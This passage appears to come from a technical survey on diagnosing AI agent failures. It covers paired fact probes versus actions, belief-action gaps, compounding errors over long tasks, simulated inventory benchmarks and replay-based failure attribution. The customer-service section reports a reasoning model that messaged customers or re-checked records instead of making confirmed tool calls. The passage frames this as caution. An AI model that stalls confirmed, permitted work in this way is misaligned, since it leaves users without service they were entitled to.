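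They argue that different kinds of sensor fail for different physical reasons, which should keep c small. That is plausible for many failures, but someone has to measure c, and Butler and Finelli's objection to redundant programs applies to sensors too. Perception and planning failures can also share a cause. If the training data contain no overturned trucks, the detector may misjudge one, and the planner may respond badly even when the detector is right.

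Evaluators can detect dependence more easily by testing under suspected shared causes of misses. A random sample of 30,000 encounters would include only about 30 in fog and would have a 47% chance of containing no joint miss. A test of 300 encounters in fog would produce seven or eight joint misses on average, so it would reveal the dependence with a hundredth of the encounters, provided the evaluator already suspects that fog is a shared cause.

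## Testing what a language-model agent knows separately from what it does

An evaluator can ask a language model that runs an agent about the facts of a situation and, separately, what to do next. The evaluator uses questions because the model rarely has a separate forecast or list of objects that could be replaced with a correct one. A factual probe is a question about the current situation with a known answer, such as whether a customer's order arrived within the last 30 days.

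For a paired test, the evaluator saves the state of the agent's task at one moment: the goal, what the agent has done and seen so far, the rules, and the possible next actions. The model answers each factual probe and the next-action question from this saved state, without seeing the other questions or its answers to them. Otherwise, a question about the delivery date could remind it to check the date before paying. The evaluator sorts the results into four outcomes. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li and colleagues warn that each outcome suggests a conclusion that doesn't follow from it.

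| Factual probes | Action | What the outcome does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| all correct | correct | that the model understood everything relevant |
| all correct | wrong | that the fault lies purely in the decision |
| at least one wrong | wrong | that the misreading caused the wrong action |
| at least one wrong | correct | that the model took a shortcut |

### Wrong actions despite correct answers

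Li and colleagues ran the paired test on 19,663 saved states. Most came from three text simulations, in which an agent does household chores, moves around a grid or follows recipes. The rest included airline and retail customer service and software repair. The researchers worked out the acceptable actions using only what the agent had seen, as a fair reference policy requires. The test is open-loop and covers single decisions, so it doesn't show how errors add up over a long task.

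They tested seventeen fast systems, which choose from a list of actions without writing out reasoning, and used the reasoning model GPT-6.1 for comparison. The table gives results for five of the eighteen systems. The figures are percentages of all states, except in the last column.

| System | Facts right, action right | Facts right, action wrong | A fact wrong, action right | A fact wrong, action wrong | Share of wrong actions with every fact right |
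|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 84.4 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 85% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 73.5 | 15.3 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 81% |
| JEV | 66.0 | 17.3 | 10.4 | 6.4 | 73% |
| Torchcast-27B | 60.4 | 25.3 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 79% |
| Kev-9B | 41.6 | 18.4 | 21.0 | 19.0 | 49% |

For the six most accurate systems, 73–85% of wrong actions came with correct answers to every probe. This share depends heavily on how often a system reads the state correctly. JEV, a commercial decision model, answered every probe correctly in 83% of states. If reading had no connection with acting, about 83% of its wrong actions would have fallen in those states, but only 73% did. JEV chose wrongly in 21% of the states it read correctly and in 38% of the others. Misreading is therefore associated with worse actions, but most of JEV's wrong actions still came with correct readings because it misread far fewer states than it read correctly.

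The same arithmetic partly explains why the share rises as systems become more accurate. GPT-6.1 answered every probe correctly in 94% of states, so a wrong action could coincide with a misreading in only the other 6%.

It seems more useful to estimate how much JEV's accuracy would improve if it misread fewer states. If JEV chose as well in the states it misread as in those it read correctly, its accuracy would rise from 76.3% to 79.2%, removing about an eighth of its errors. This estimate is rough because the misread states may be harder for other reasons. Torchcast-27B has even more to gain than JEV from better decisions. It answered every probe correctly in 86% of states, more often than JEV, but chose a correct action in only 68%.

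Models with perfect action scores can also differ in how well they read the state. In the software-repair states, JEV and Gemma both chose the correct next action every time, but JEV answered 85% of the probes correctly and Gemma 97%.

The wrong actions clustered on the same states. Fourteen of the fast systems chose correctly more than half the time, but all fourteen got every fact right and still chose a wrong action on the same 141 states, when none would be expected by chance. GPT-6.1 chose correctly on only 40% of these states. The states may be hard, the probes may have left out a fact that every system needed, or the list of acceptable actions may have been too short.

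### Errors in the answer key

Li and colleagues checked the list of acceptable actions in the three simulations by calculating the shortest way to finish the task after each action marked wrong. Between 5% and 42% of these actions were optimal, depending on the system and the simulation. The problem was greatest for GPT-6.1. When it had every fact right but its action was marked wrong, the action was optimal 34% of the time in the household tasks, 64% in the grid and 96% in the recipe games. The 85% in the table therefore includes many choices that were not mistakes.

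In customer service, GPT-6.1 scored lower than several fast systems, mainly because it was more cautious. When the expected action was a tool call, typically a change the customer had just confirmed, it wrote to the customer instead in 16.7% of cases and looked something up again in another 5.3%. Together these made up 80% of its errors in these cases. The test took its expected actions from successful conversations, so it counted extra caution as a mistake, although a company might well prefer that caution before a large refund.

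Some probes had faulty answers too. In 303 household states, the expected answer to "where is the agent?" named a different piece of furniture from the one in the text, though both were at the same spot. A system that read the text correctly was therefore marked wrong. Removing these states and others with similar faults raised the share of household errors in which the system had every fact right from 81% to 89% for Gemma and from 66% to 71% for JEV. Faults in the two answer keys shifted this share in opposite directions, so an evaluator has to audit both before comparing strong systems.

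### When the decision is to blame

Even with perfect answer keys, a model that answers every probe correctly may lack a fact it needs because no probe asked about it. Li and colleagues give a condition that rules this out. The evaluator groups together all the states that have the same correct probe answers, keeping the goal, the rules and the rest of the context fixed. The probes are sufficient for a group if at least one action is acceptable in every state in it:

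G(s₁) ∩ G(s₂) ∩ … ∩ G(sₙ) ≠ ∅,

where G(s) is the set of acceptable actions in state s. If no such action exists, even a perfect decision rule could not choose correctly from the probe answers alone, so the evaluator can't blame a wrong action on the decision. Checking the condition doesn't require running the model.

Suppose the refund agent must refuse a refund if the order arrived more than 30 days ago. Otherwise, it must pay if the customer has sent a receipt and ask for one if not.

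| Arrived within 30 days? | Receipt sent? | Acceptable action |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | pay |
| yes | no | ask for a receipt |
| no | yes | refuse |
| no | no | refuse |

If the probes ask about both facts, then each row is a separate group with one acceptable action, and the condition holds. An agent that answers both probes correctly but still pays without a receipt has failed to use facts it can state.

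If the only probe asks about the delivery date, the answer "yes" covers customers with and without a receipt. These two cases require different actions, so the condition fails, and an agent that pays without a receipt may not have detected that it was missing. One probe is enough for late requests, because the answer "no" covers two states that both require a refusal.

All the states in the group must share an acceptable action, so an evaluator who compares them only two at a time can miss a failure. Suppose the probes establish only that the company owes the customer a card refund, store credit or a replacement. One customer's item is out of stock, which leaves a card refund or credit. Another customer's card has expired, which leaves credit or a replacement. A third has no store account, which leaves a card refund or a replacement. Any two of these customers share an acceptable remedy,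 but no remedy suits all three.

In a small, fully specified task, a program can check every possible state. In records of real use, an evaluator can only search for counterexamples, and finding none doesn't prove that the probes are sufficient. Meeting the condition also doesn't show that the model uses the facts when it acts.

### A test in which the facts are enough

Li and colleagues generated 1,200 states that meet the condition. Half involve a support agent following a refund policy, and half involve a robot following household rules. Each state has four rules in order of priority. The agent must follow the first rule that applies, or take a default action if none does. The record of events establishes eight yes-or-no facts. Four determine the correct action, and the other four are distractions that make a wrong action look plausible. Later events can reverse earlier facts. The researchers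 confirmed that every combination of the four relevant facts has exactly one correct action.

They then varied the input, giving the systems the full record, only a list of the eight facts, or the full record plus their own earlier probe answers.

| System | Full record | Facts alone | Record plus own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 79.1% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.7% | 99.4% | 95.5% |
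| OpenAI Decisions | 79.2% | 100% | 93.7% |
| GPT-6.1 | 92.8% | 100% | 93.1% |

JEV and Qwen3.8-27B correctly answered at least 97% of the probes about the relevant facts, and both applied the rules almost perfectly to a plain list of facts. Their accuracy was about 20 points lower when they had to find the facts and apply the rules in one step. Adding answers to the input improved accuracy, but adding the same amount of irrelevant information lowered JEV's accuracy to 75.1%, so longer input doesn't explain the improvement. Gemma chose correctly 99.1% of the time from the full record, so the weakness isn't common to all fast systems.

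JEV never applied a rule whose condition was false. In 125 of its 251 errors it skipped the correct rule for a later one whose condition also held, in 103 it acted on a distracting fact, and in 23 it took the default action when a rule applied. Moving the decisive events to the end of the record and removing the distractions each raised its accuracy by about 8 points, but neither change stopped it from applying rules in the wrong order.

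Because the rules were explicit, a short program could work out the action from a system's own answers. Without any change to the models, this raised accuracy to 99.6% for JEV and 98.7% for Qwen3.8-27B, and from about 59% to 100% for Clef, another fast system. The method needs a second set of questions, but an evaluator can limit the number of extra requests. When the researchers queried JEV again only if its confidence was below 0.7, they made a second request in 38% of states and its accuracy reached 93.2%.

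By contrast, GPT-6.1's errors on these generated states were mostly misreadings, although most of its errors on the original 19,663 states were not. It had all four relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors, and in 62 it applied a rule whose condition was false. Its answers repeated the misreadings, so adding them to the record helped very little.

Oracle replacement would lead to a different diagnosis of JEV than the probes do. Giving JEV the correct facts alone raises its accuracy from 79.1% to 100%, so dividing the loss into A and W would put all 20.9 points in W, the effect of the model's error. But JEV could already state nearly all of those facts when asked. It loses the points in combining scattered facts before it chooses, a step that could be counted as part of either the model or action selection. An engineer who saw only the replacement result might train JEV to read more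 accurately, which would improve its performance very little.

### Facts and subgoals on the original states

Supplying correct probe answers helped much less on a sample of 2,783 original states, where the probes may not be sufficient. It raised accuracy by 2.9 to 7.1 points for most of the fast systems and by 1.3 points for GPT-6.1.

Adding a system's own answers corrected many errors, including 32% of the choices JEV had gotten wrong despite having every fact right. But for JEV and three other strong systems, it also made 2–4% of the previously correct choices wrong, and there were about five times as many correct choices as wrong ones with every fact right. JEV's net gain was 2.1 points.

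Li and colleagues tested systems on 644 household states, asking about 26 questions per state to cover everything a planner would need. They also asked for the next subgoal, such as searching for an object or putting it in its place. JEV answered most of the factual questions almost perfectly, and giving it the correct facts raised its accuracy by only 5.3 points, from 71.6%. Giving it the correct subgoal raised accuracy by 16.3 points, and giving it both raised accuracy by 21.3. The correct subgoal raised accuracy by between 6 and 28 points for the other fast systems, and by less than 1 point for GPT-6.1.

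Some of this gain was inevitable because the researchers derived the correct subgoal from the acceptable actions, so stating it rules out many of the wrong ones. When asked for the subgoal, JEV named the correct one in only 66.8% of states, which is better evidence that it plans poorly. But poor planning doesn't explain all of its errors. In 37% of them, JEV had correctly answered separate questions about the facts and the subgoal.

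Correct information can also make a system perform worse. In some states, the agent had found one object it needed but not another. Gemma's accuracy in these states fell from 65.9% to 34.1% when the researchers gave it a correct list of facts that included the places it had not yet searched. It went to search those places instead of fetching the object it had already found.

### Other tests of knowing and doing

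A gap between knowing and doing also appears in models that write out their reasoning. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Gemma2 27B, a model from 2024, 50 turns to press coloured buttons that paid random rewards with different unknown averages. They told it to follow the upper confidence bound rule, which gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest. In the version that the model wrote out in one example, the score is

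average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of presses and n is the number of presses of that button. The second term is large for buttons the agent has rarely pressed and infinite for untried ones, so the rule tries every button at least once.

The model's calculations gave the correct button the highest score 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the most promising of the buttons it had already tried. In the published example, it gave the untried buttons an infinite score, then named green as the highest, with a score of about 1.47.

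Here the calculation and the choice are in the same text, so the scores were available to the model when it chose. A paired test can't guarantee this, because the facts are checked separately. But treating 1.47 as higher than infinity could equally count as a mistake in reasoning or a failure to act on knowledge. The failure also seems to be mainly a lack of exploration. When Schmied and colleagues made the agent try every button at the start, its results came close to the correct algorithm's.

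*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) divides poker agents' errors more finely by checking each decision against the numbers and the rule the agent had just written down. In 37.8% of the errors, the agent had badly misjudged its chance of winning. In 33.4%, it stated plausible numbers and the correct rule but didn't follow the rule. The rest were borderline cases. A second model had a different mix of errors, so these proportions don't describe language models in general.

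In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,076 tasks. They asked the models which tools each task required, which is part of the decision itself rather than a fact behind it, and separately had them attempt the task. Some tasks needed tools throughout, some needed none, and mixed tasks needed them only for certain steps.

On the mixed tasks, GPT-4o was wrong about the tools in both tests 89% of the time. GPT-5.5, a newer reasoning model, was wrong in both 28% of the time, but in another 57% of tasks it named the correct tools and then used a different set. But for Qwen3-235B, on tasks that needed tools throughout, the gap between naming and using the correct tools was smaller with reasoning. The version without reasoning named the correct tools but used the wrong ones 44% of the time, compared with 4% for the version with reasoning.

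Asking about the tools avoids the problem of missing facts, because a correct answer determines which tools to use. But the benchmark defines a wrong action strictly. GPT-5.5 used exactly the expected tools in only 15% of the mixed tasks but completed 85% of them correctly, so most of its "wrong" tool use still produced a correct result. Whether this counts as failure depends on the written requirement. An unnecessary web search wastes a little time, but opening a customer's record unnecessarily may be unacceptable.

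### Beliefs inside the network

A model's internal activity, like its answers to questions, can be evidence of what it knows. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also examined this activity in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. Their agent, the open model gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small text maze. The researchers trained classifiers to identify the agent's position and the state of the key and door from the model's internal activity, both before it began to reason and just before it acted.

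They then calculated the belief–action gap, which is how much worse the chosen action was than the best single action given the decoded belief. In the braking example, a car that forecasts a 10% chance of a pedestrian and drives on has an expected cost of 10. Braking would have an expected cost of 0.9, so the gap is 9.1. The remaining 0.9 is the value of perfect information, the expected cost the car could avoid only by knowing for certain whether the object was a pedestrian. The gap measures the decision against the car's own forecast, even if that forecast is wrong. A car with a faulty forecast of 0.1% that drives on therefore has a gap of zero, because driving on is the better action given that forecast.

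Over 3,194 decisions in the maze, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. However, the position classifier's accuracy at identifying the exact square also fell, from 35% to 13%. Reasoning therefore seems to have made the agent's actions fit its decoded beliefs better without making those beliefs more precise.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. The researchers inferred the value of each maze position, which the calculation requires, from the agent's own choices, separately before and after reasoning. On positions left out of the fitting, the inferred values predicted only 29% of actions before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions.

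Okcu and colleagues also asked the model direct questions about the maze. In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, the model correctly answered that the way was blocked. Three cases are only an illustration, but a larger count is consistent with them. The agent's preferred action changed 682 times during reasoning, and any of its six answers about the current state switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those changes, so most changes in action had no visible connection with a corrected fact.

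### Whether the answers reflect what drives the action

A model may answer a probe correctly by finding something in the record that played no part in its action. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen with their own separate questions. In that case, a correct answer shows that the model could find the fact, but not that it knew the fact when it acted.

Some results in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* support this objection. In 149 of its 250 errors on the generated states, OpenAI Decisions applied a rule whose condition was false. In at least 131 of those 149, it had answered all four relevant probes correctly, so its choices conflicted with its own answers. GPT-6.1 gave the expected subgoal in only 35% of household states but chose a correct action in 95%, so its actions can't depend on the subgoal it gives.

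Classifiers that read a network's internal state can miss information that the model states correctly. On 15 maze states, the model's answers about nearby walls were always correct, while the classifiers were right between 73% and 100% of the time, depending on the direction. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) reports the reverse in games with hidden information, where classifiers were more accurate than the models' stated answers in four of five comparisons. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing either. The results may differ because the whole maze is visible and a separate question gives the model another chance to examine it, whereas the games require the model to infer an opponent's strategy or hidden card.

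Information that a classifier can find may also have no effect on the action. When Okcu and colleagues altered the network's activity in a direction associated with a particular action, the agent switched to that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as for a random alteration. Adding a sentence to the agent's written reasoning in favour of its second choice changed its preferred action in 62.5% of cases when it was almost certain and in every case when it was least certain. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that acting optimally on the decoded beliefs would have improved the result in about 95% of games, but the models didn't play consistently better when the researchers put those beliefs in the prompt.

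In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a way to test the objection using only a model's outputs. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate conversation, what to do. If a stated probability of 30% includes everything the model used about the disease, then among patients given that probability, those it chose to treat should be ill no more often than the others. If 40% of the treated patients were ill and only 20% of the untreated ones, the model must have used information that the stated probability left out. This holds whatever value the model places on treating or not treating.

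The test can reject a stated belief but can't confirm one, since an agent that reports and acts at random would also pass. Yamin and colleagues therefore also check that a higher stated probability of illness makes the model more likely to choose actions suited to ill patients. Across four medical settings, the models' choices reflected information missing from their stated probabilities, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

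*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) reports a compatible result. It infers a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and uses it to predict the model's responses to new prompts. The predictions generally work better for more capable models, so the objection seems weaker for them. However, an evaluator can't assume that a result from medical questions applies to refunds.

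A more direct check is to change one fact in the record, then test again what the agent knows and what it does. Li and colleagues edited single fields in customer-service records so that the policy required a different tool call. JEV, Clef, Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B answered every probe about the edited records correctly, but across 83 matched cases they changed the call only 22% to 57% of the time. Eikos-27B changed the call after 72% of the relevant edits and never after an irrelevant one.

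For the refund agent, the evaluator could change the delivery date from 10 days ago to 50 days ago. If the agent then gives a different answer about the date but still pays the refund, the date isn't influencing the decision as the rules require. The evaluator can show this without determining what the model believes.

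## Finding the cause of failure in long tasks

A factual probe examines one decision at a time, but an agent that handles a product recall may take 60 steps before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. Small error rates add up over that many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, describe this with a simple model. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the agent never corrects a mistake, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. The longest task it can complete with probability s is then about

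H = ln s / ln p steps.

An agent has an even chance of completing a task with H steps when H is about 69 if its success rate per step, p, is 99%, and about 693 if p is 99.9%. A short test of single steps would barely distinguish these two agents.

The effects of a mistake may also appear long after it. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a team of language-model agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12, another overlooked a film in it at step 16, and the team answered five instead of six at step 19. The mistake to correct is the one at step 16. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) argues that the step that carries out a harmful action, such as a forbidden refund, is usually not the step where the agent decided on it.

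Early mistakes can make later steps harder. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents fixed a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each repair started from a correct version, but only 36.5% when they built on their own earlier work.

### Comparing an agent with a fair reference policy

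*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tests language models on a long task, ordering stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden processes affect the importer's costs: customer demand, the supplier's condition, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. Each week the agent sees only imperfect signs of these processes, such as how long ships wait for a berth. Sea freight through the canal normally costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 and takes one, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20. With every order, the agent must write down what it believes is happening.

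Some earlier benchmarks compare agents with a reference policy that sees the hidden facts, which can make a sensible decision look like a mistake. In the canal example, a sudden collapse in the number of ships passing through may mean that the canal has closed, or it may be a false alarm, and the counts are identical in the first week. If the canal was under watch the week before, the simulator moves to a closure with probability 50% and to a false alarm with probability 20%. After a collapse, the correct probability of a closure is therefore 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 71%. Paying for protection may well be the right choice on that evidence, but if the alarm turns out to be false, the agent will be compared with a reference policy that paid nothing.

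Suppose a reference policy with access to the hidden facts spends $6,000, a good policy limited to the agent's observations spends $7,000, and the agent spends $8,500. The agent spends $2,500 more than the first policy, but $1,000 of that comes from facts it could not see. The second policy is a fair reference because it has the same observations as the agent, and comparing the two leaves a shortfall of $1,500. That shortfall may come from misreading the evidence, responding badly to it, or both, which is why Deb and Krishnan also grade the agent's written beliefs.

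The fair reference uses a Bayes filter for each hidden process. The filter starts with last week's probabilities, applies the known chance of each change, and then gives more weight to the states that best explain this week's signs. The policy samples about 200 possible futures from these probabilities, estimates the cost of each action on a short list across them, and chooses the action with the lowest cost. This is feasible because the six processes are independent of one another and of the agent's orders. This independence also means that a seed, the number that starts the simulator's random generator, fixes the hidden events for all 26 weeks, so every policy faces the same ones.

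At the other end of the scale is a simple rule that ignores all the signs. Each week it orders enough to bring stock and outstanding orders up to about 93 units, which covers four weeks of average demand plus a safety margin. The skill score gives the agent's position between the two:

skill = (cost of the simple rule − cost of the agent) / (cost of the simple rule − cost of the reference).

On seed 1, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference cost $6,932 on average over 20 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. Its skill was

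(9,101 − 8,539) / (9,101 − 6,932) = 562 / 2,169 ≈ 0.26,

so it saved about a quarter of what the reference saved by using the signs. The table gives the results over all fifty seeds. The skill figures leave out one seed on which the simple rule was cheaper than the reference.

| Model | Hidden problems detected | Mean skill | Median skill | Seeds on which it beat the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
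| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 0.65 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 0.45 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | −0.08 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 0.15 | 28 of 50 |

All four models usually named a problem within a week of its start, and the two with the lowest skill were slightly faster than the others, so detection can't explain the large differences in cost. The exact skill scores are less certain, because each model had only one run per seed and the score is a ratio. If the simple rule and the reference differ by only $500, an agent that spends $500 more than the simple rule scores −1. DeepSeek beat the simple rule on more than half of the seeds, so its negative mean comes from some very costly episodes.

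### Reacting too little and too much

Claude Sonnet 5 reacted too little on seed 1. In week 16, it recognized the coming port congestion, which lasted from week 17 to week 24 while demand rose. By week 22, the model had been out of stock for two weeks, but it ordered nothing because it had 104 units in transit. Many of those units were delayed by the congestion it had identified. The reference kept placing modest orders, which arrived as the port cleared.

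DeepSeek V4 Pro overreacted to a two-week canal closure on seed 25. Within two weeks of correctly identifying the closure, it fixed its freight price for four weeks, bought air freight and ordered 80 units, although it already had 117 in transit and sold about 20 a week. Its skill for the episode was −1.45. Claude Sonnet 5 made the same kind of mistake elsewhere. On each of the nine seeds where it did worse than the simple rule, it spent more on air freight alone than its entire excess cost, and about nine in ten of those air orders coincided with a real disruption.

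Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models' failures lie mainly in control, which corresponds to action selection. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that the failures don't come from overlooking problems. An agent can identify port congestion and still misjudge how long it will last or when its goods will arrive. When Claude counted the trapped units as available stock, it poorly predicted the result of ordering nothing, which is an error in the predictive model. Grading the agent's written estimates of duration and arrival dates would help separate prediction errors from action selection errors.

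The researchers also measured how often the agent ran out of stock in problem weeks. Depending on the model, this happened in 24–34% of the weeks when the agent had correctly identified the problem and 11–19% of the weeks when it had not. Diagnosis is unlikely to cause shortages, but severe problems are both easier to notice and more likely to empty the shelves. A shortage may also result from an order placed weeks earlier, so running out in a correctly diagnosed week is not direct evidence that the agent knew about the problem but failed to act. The measure misses overreaction too, because an agent that buys too much rarely runs out. Comparing the agent's shortages with the reference's in the same weeks would at least hold the severity of the problems constant.

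The reference has an advantage over the agents because it knows the simulator's true probabilities, while they receive only a description in words. This could matter on seed 1. Port congestion in the simulator lasts at most eight weeks, so the reference could work out in week 22 that a sea order would probably arrive just as the port reopened, but Claude did not have that figure. Part of Claude's shortfall may therefore come from a lack of knowledge, and giving the agents the same probabilities would show how much.

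### Supplying the plan and the knowledge

An evaluator can also give the agent a correct plan and all the facts it needs, so that only execution remains. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to each of several five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The words supply the plan and the dictionary supplies the facts, so the model has no steps to choose. A failure on this test therefore can't come from poor planning, but it could still come from some faults in the predictive model, because the language model has to keep track of the total, which is part of representing the present situation.

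Five of the seven smaller models tested were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per step would produce the same result, but the models' accuracy fell as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's previous answers, making either all of them correct or a chosen share wrong. With a fully correct record, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the input was part of the cause. Much larger models were nearly perfect with the same record. But adding wrong answers reduced the accuracy of models of every size. They call this effect self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show it, even when all their previous answers were wrong. For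 models that self-condition, the formula pᵗ overestimates reliability if p comes from a test of first steps, because one mistake makes the next more likely.

They also measured how many additions reasoning models could perform in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 performed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the error rate were constant, GPT-5 would make about one error in 9,800 steps (99.99% accuracy) and Gemini about one in 540 (99.8%).

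Those models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. A follow-up, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), used the same Qwen3 models and measured several component skills within the same runs. The models could still maintain a counter that only went up by one at a time in runs long enough for the running sum to fail. The follow-up attributes the difference to the lookup and two-digit addition that the sum requires at every turn. An execution limit measured on one task is therefore a poor guide to the limit on another, so evaluators should create a version of the test for the work their own agent does.

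For the refund agent, an evaluator could supply the correct list of orders and amounts for a recall and check whether the agent pays exactly those refunds. If it does, its earlier failures came from working out the list, and if it doesn't, execution is at least part of the problem. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a finding that a poorly specified plan does more damage than no plan, so the supplied plan has to be good. Many real tasks have several correct plans, so an agent that departs from the supplied one may not have made a mistake.

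### Locating the decisive step in a record

Evaluators often have only the record of a failed run. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 such records from teams of language-model agents. The task is to identify the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives the original accuracies for identifying the decisive step as 25.5% on one part of the benchmark and 8.8% on the other.

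Results have since improved. Deng and colleagues' program identified the correct step in 52.7% of the 184 records and the correct agent in 72.3%. With the same language model, the best of seven other methods identified the correct step in 43.5% of records, and prompting the model to read the whole record did so in 17.9%. The program first maps which steps used information from earlier ones. It then looks for steps that may have broken the task's requirements, traces where each possible error came from and what it affected, and uses a language model to choose among these errors.

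The same program reached 80.3% on 300 text records from *Who&When Pro*, a newer benchmark of 12,326 failures. The benchmark's developers replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly, injected an error, and kept only the cases in which the error turned success into failure (*ReCast*, 2026). The labels are therefore much better evidence of cause than an annotator's opinion. But injected errors can be easy to recognize for reasons unrelated to their effects. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step's reasoning in isolation. It found 95–100% of the injected errors in the two agent systems that record reasoning.

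In one of these systems, the recorded reasoning almost always stopped at the injected error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's labels reached 99.7–100% accuracy, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. Three models without this training lost no more than 9 points after the same change. In a different benchmark, a word-based classifier scored higher than GPT-4.1 on injected errors (65.7% vs. 48.1%) but much lower on natural failures (20.0% vs. 54.5%). A high score on injected errors is therefore weak evidence that a method can diagnose an agent's own mistakes.

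Labels on natural failures have a different weakness because the labeled step may not have made failure unavoidable. Naagarajan and Streif studied customer-service agents that often failed by giving up before finishing. Always naming the last step, without reading the record, matched the label 67–96% of the time on three sets of these failures. The researchers replayed the runs to look for an action after which the correct actions could no longer complete the task. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had one. In the others, the goal was still reachable, so by convention the label marked where the agent gave up. On failures with a confirmed step, rules based on position did little better than chance.

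Evaluators should report how much a method improves on always naming the first, middle or last step as the cause of failure. The best of these rules scores about 16% on one part of Who&When and 12% on the other, so Deng and colleagues' 52.7% is well above both. But that score measures agreement with annotators who didn't test their answers by rerunning the task.

### Proving that a step was decisive

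To show that a step was decisive, an evaluator has to change it and see whether the run then succeeds. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) applied this single-action form of oracle replacement to 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, in a simulated online retailer. A language model read each failed run and proposed one replacement action. Five times per run, the researchers restored the state just before that step, carried out the replacement, and let the original agent continue. They then did the same with the agent's original action as a control. The repair score is the difference between the two success rates.

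The control matters because runs restarted from a random step with the original action succeeded 27.7% of the time. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses a looser standard, counting a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements turns failure into success. If an agent recovers in 20% of reruns regardless of the replacement, five attempts would produce at least one success 67% of the time.

In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and it failed because its e-mail to the customer was missing or incomplete. The language models proposed different corrections:

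| Replacement action | Successes after it | Successes with the original action | Repair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| send a better e-mail at step 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| look up an order at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| change the amount of a refund at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The results for the correction at step 43 are convincing, but the correction at step 34 needs more attempts. If it had no effect, all three successes would still occur in the attempts with the correction about 8% of the time by chance. If it does work, the failure had at least two possible repairs. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that this is common, and that benchmarks which accept only one answer make language models look worse at diagnosis than they are.

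A successful repair also doesn't prove that the repaired step was the original cause, because a late correction can undo an early mistake. To identify the earliest decisive error, the evaluator has to test the earlier candidate steps too. If two mistakes caused the failure only in combination, Shah's method uses Shapley values to divide the responsibility between them.

Grok 4.7 had the highest average repair score of the 13 models, 51.3 points over all 62 failures, though none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. Making GPT-6.1 Sol choose the last step every time reduced its score from 45.2 to 28.1. The ranking changed when Canale and Soulis scored the models on agreement about the decisive step instead of repair. In 87% of cases, GPT-6 Astra chose the step that other models chose most often, which put it first on agreement, but it ranked eighth on repair.

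All of this depends on restoring the earlier state accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and including it removed every difference. Comparing copies only with each other would have missed this fault, so evaluators should compare an unedited replay with the original run. They should also restore the environment along with the text, because deleting a wrong refund from the agent's history doesn't return the money.

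### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on whether the evaluator can simulate the task, write a correct plan for it, or restore an earlier state.

| Method | Suitable tasks | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fair reference policy | repeated decisions under hidden conditions, with a measurable cost | a simulator with known probabilities, and a record of the agent's beliefs |
| Execution test | long procedures with a plan that an expert can write down | a correct plan, all the necessary facts and a check on each step |
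| Reading the record | large numbers of failures that nobody can rerun | complete records, and a comparison with rules based only on position |
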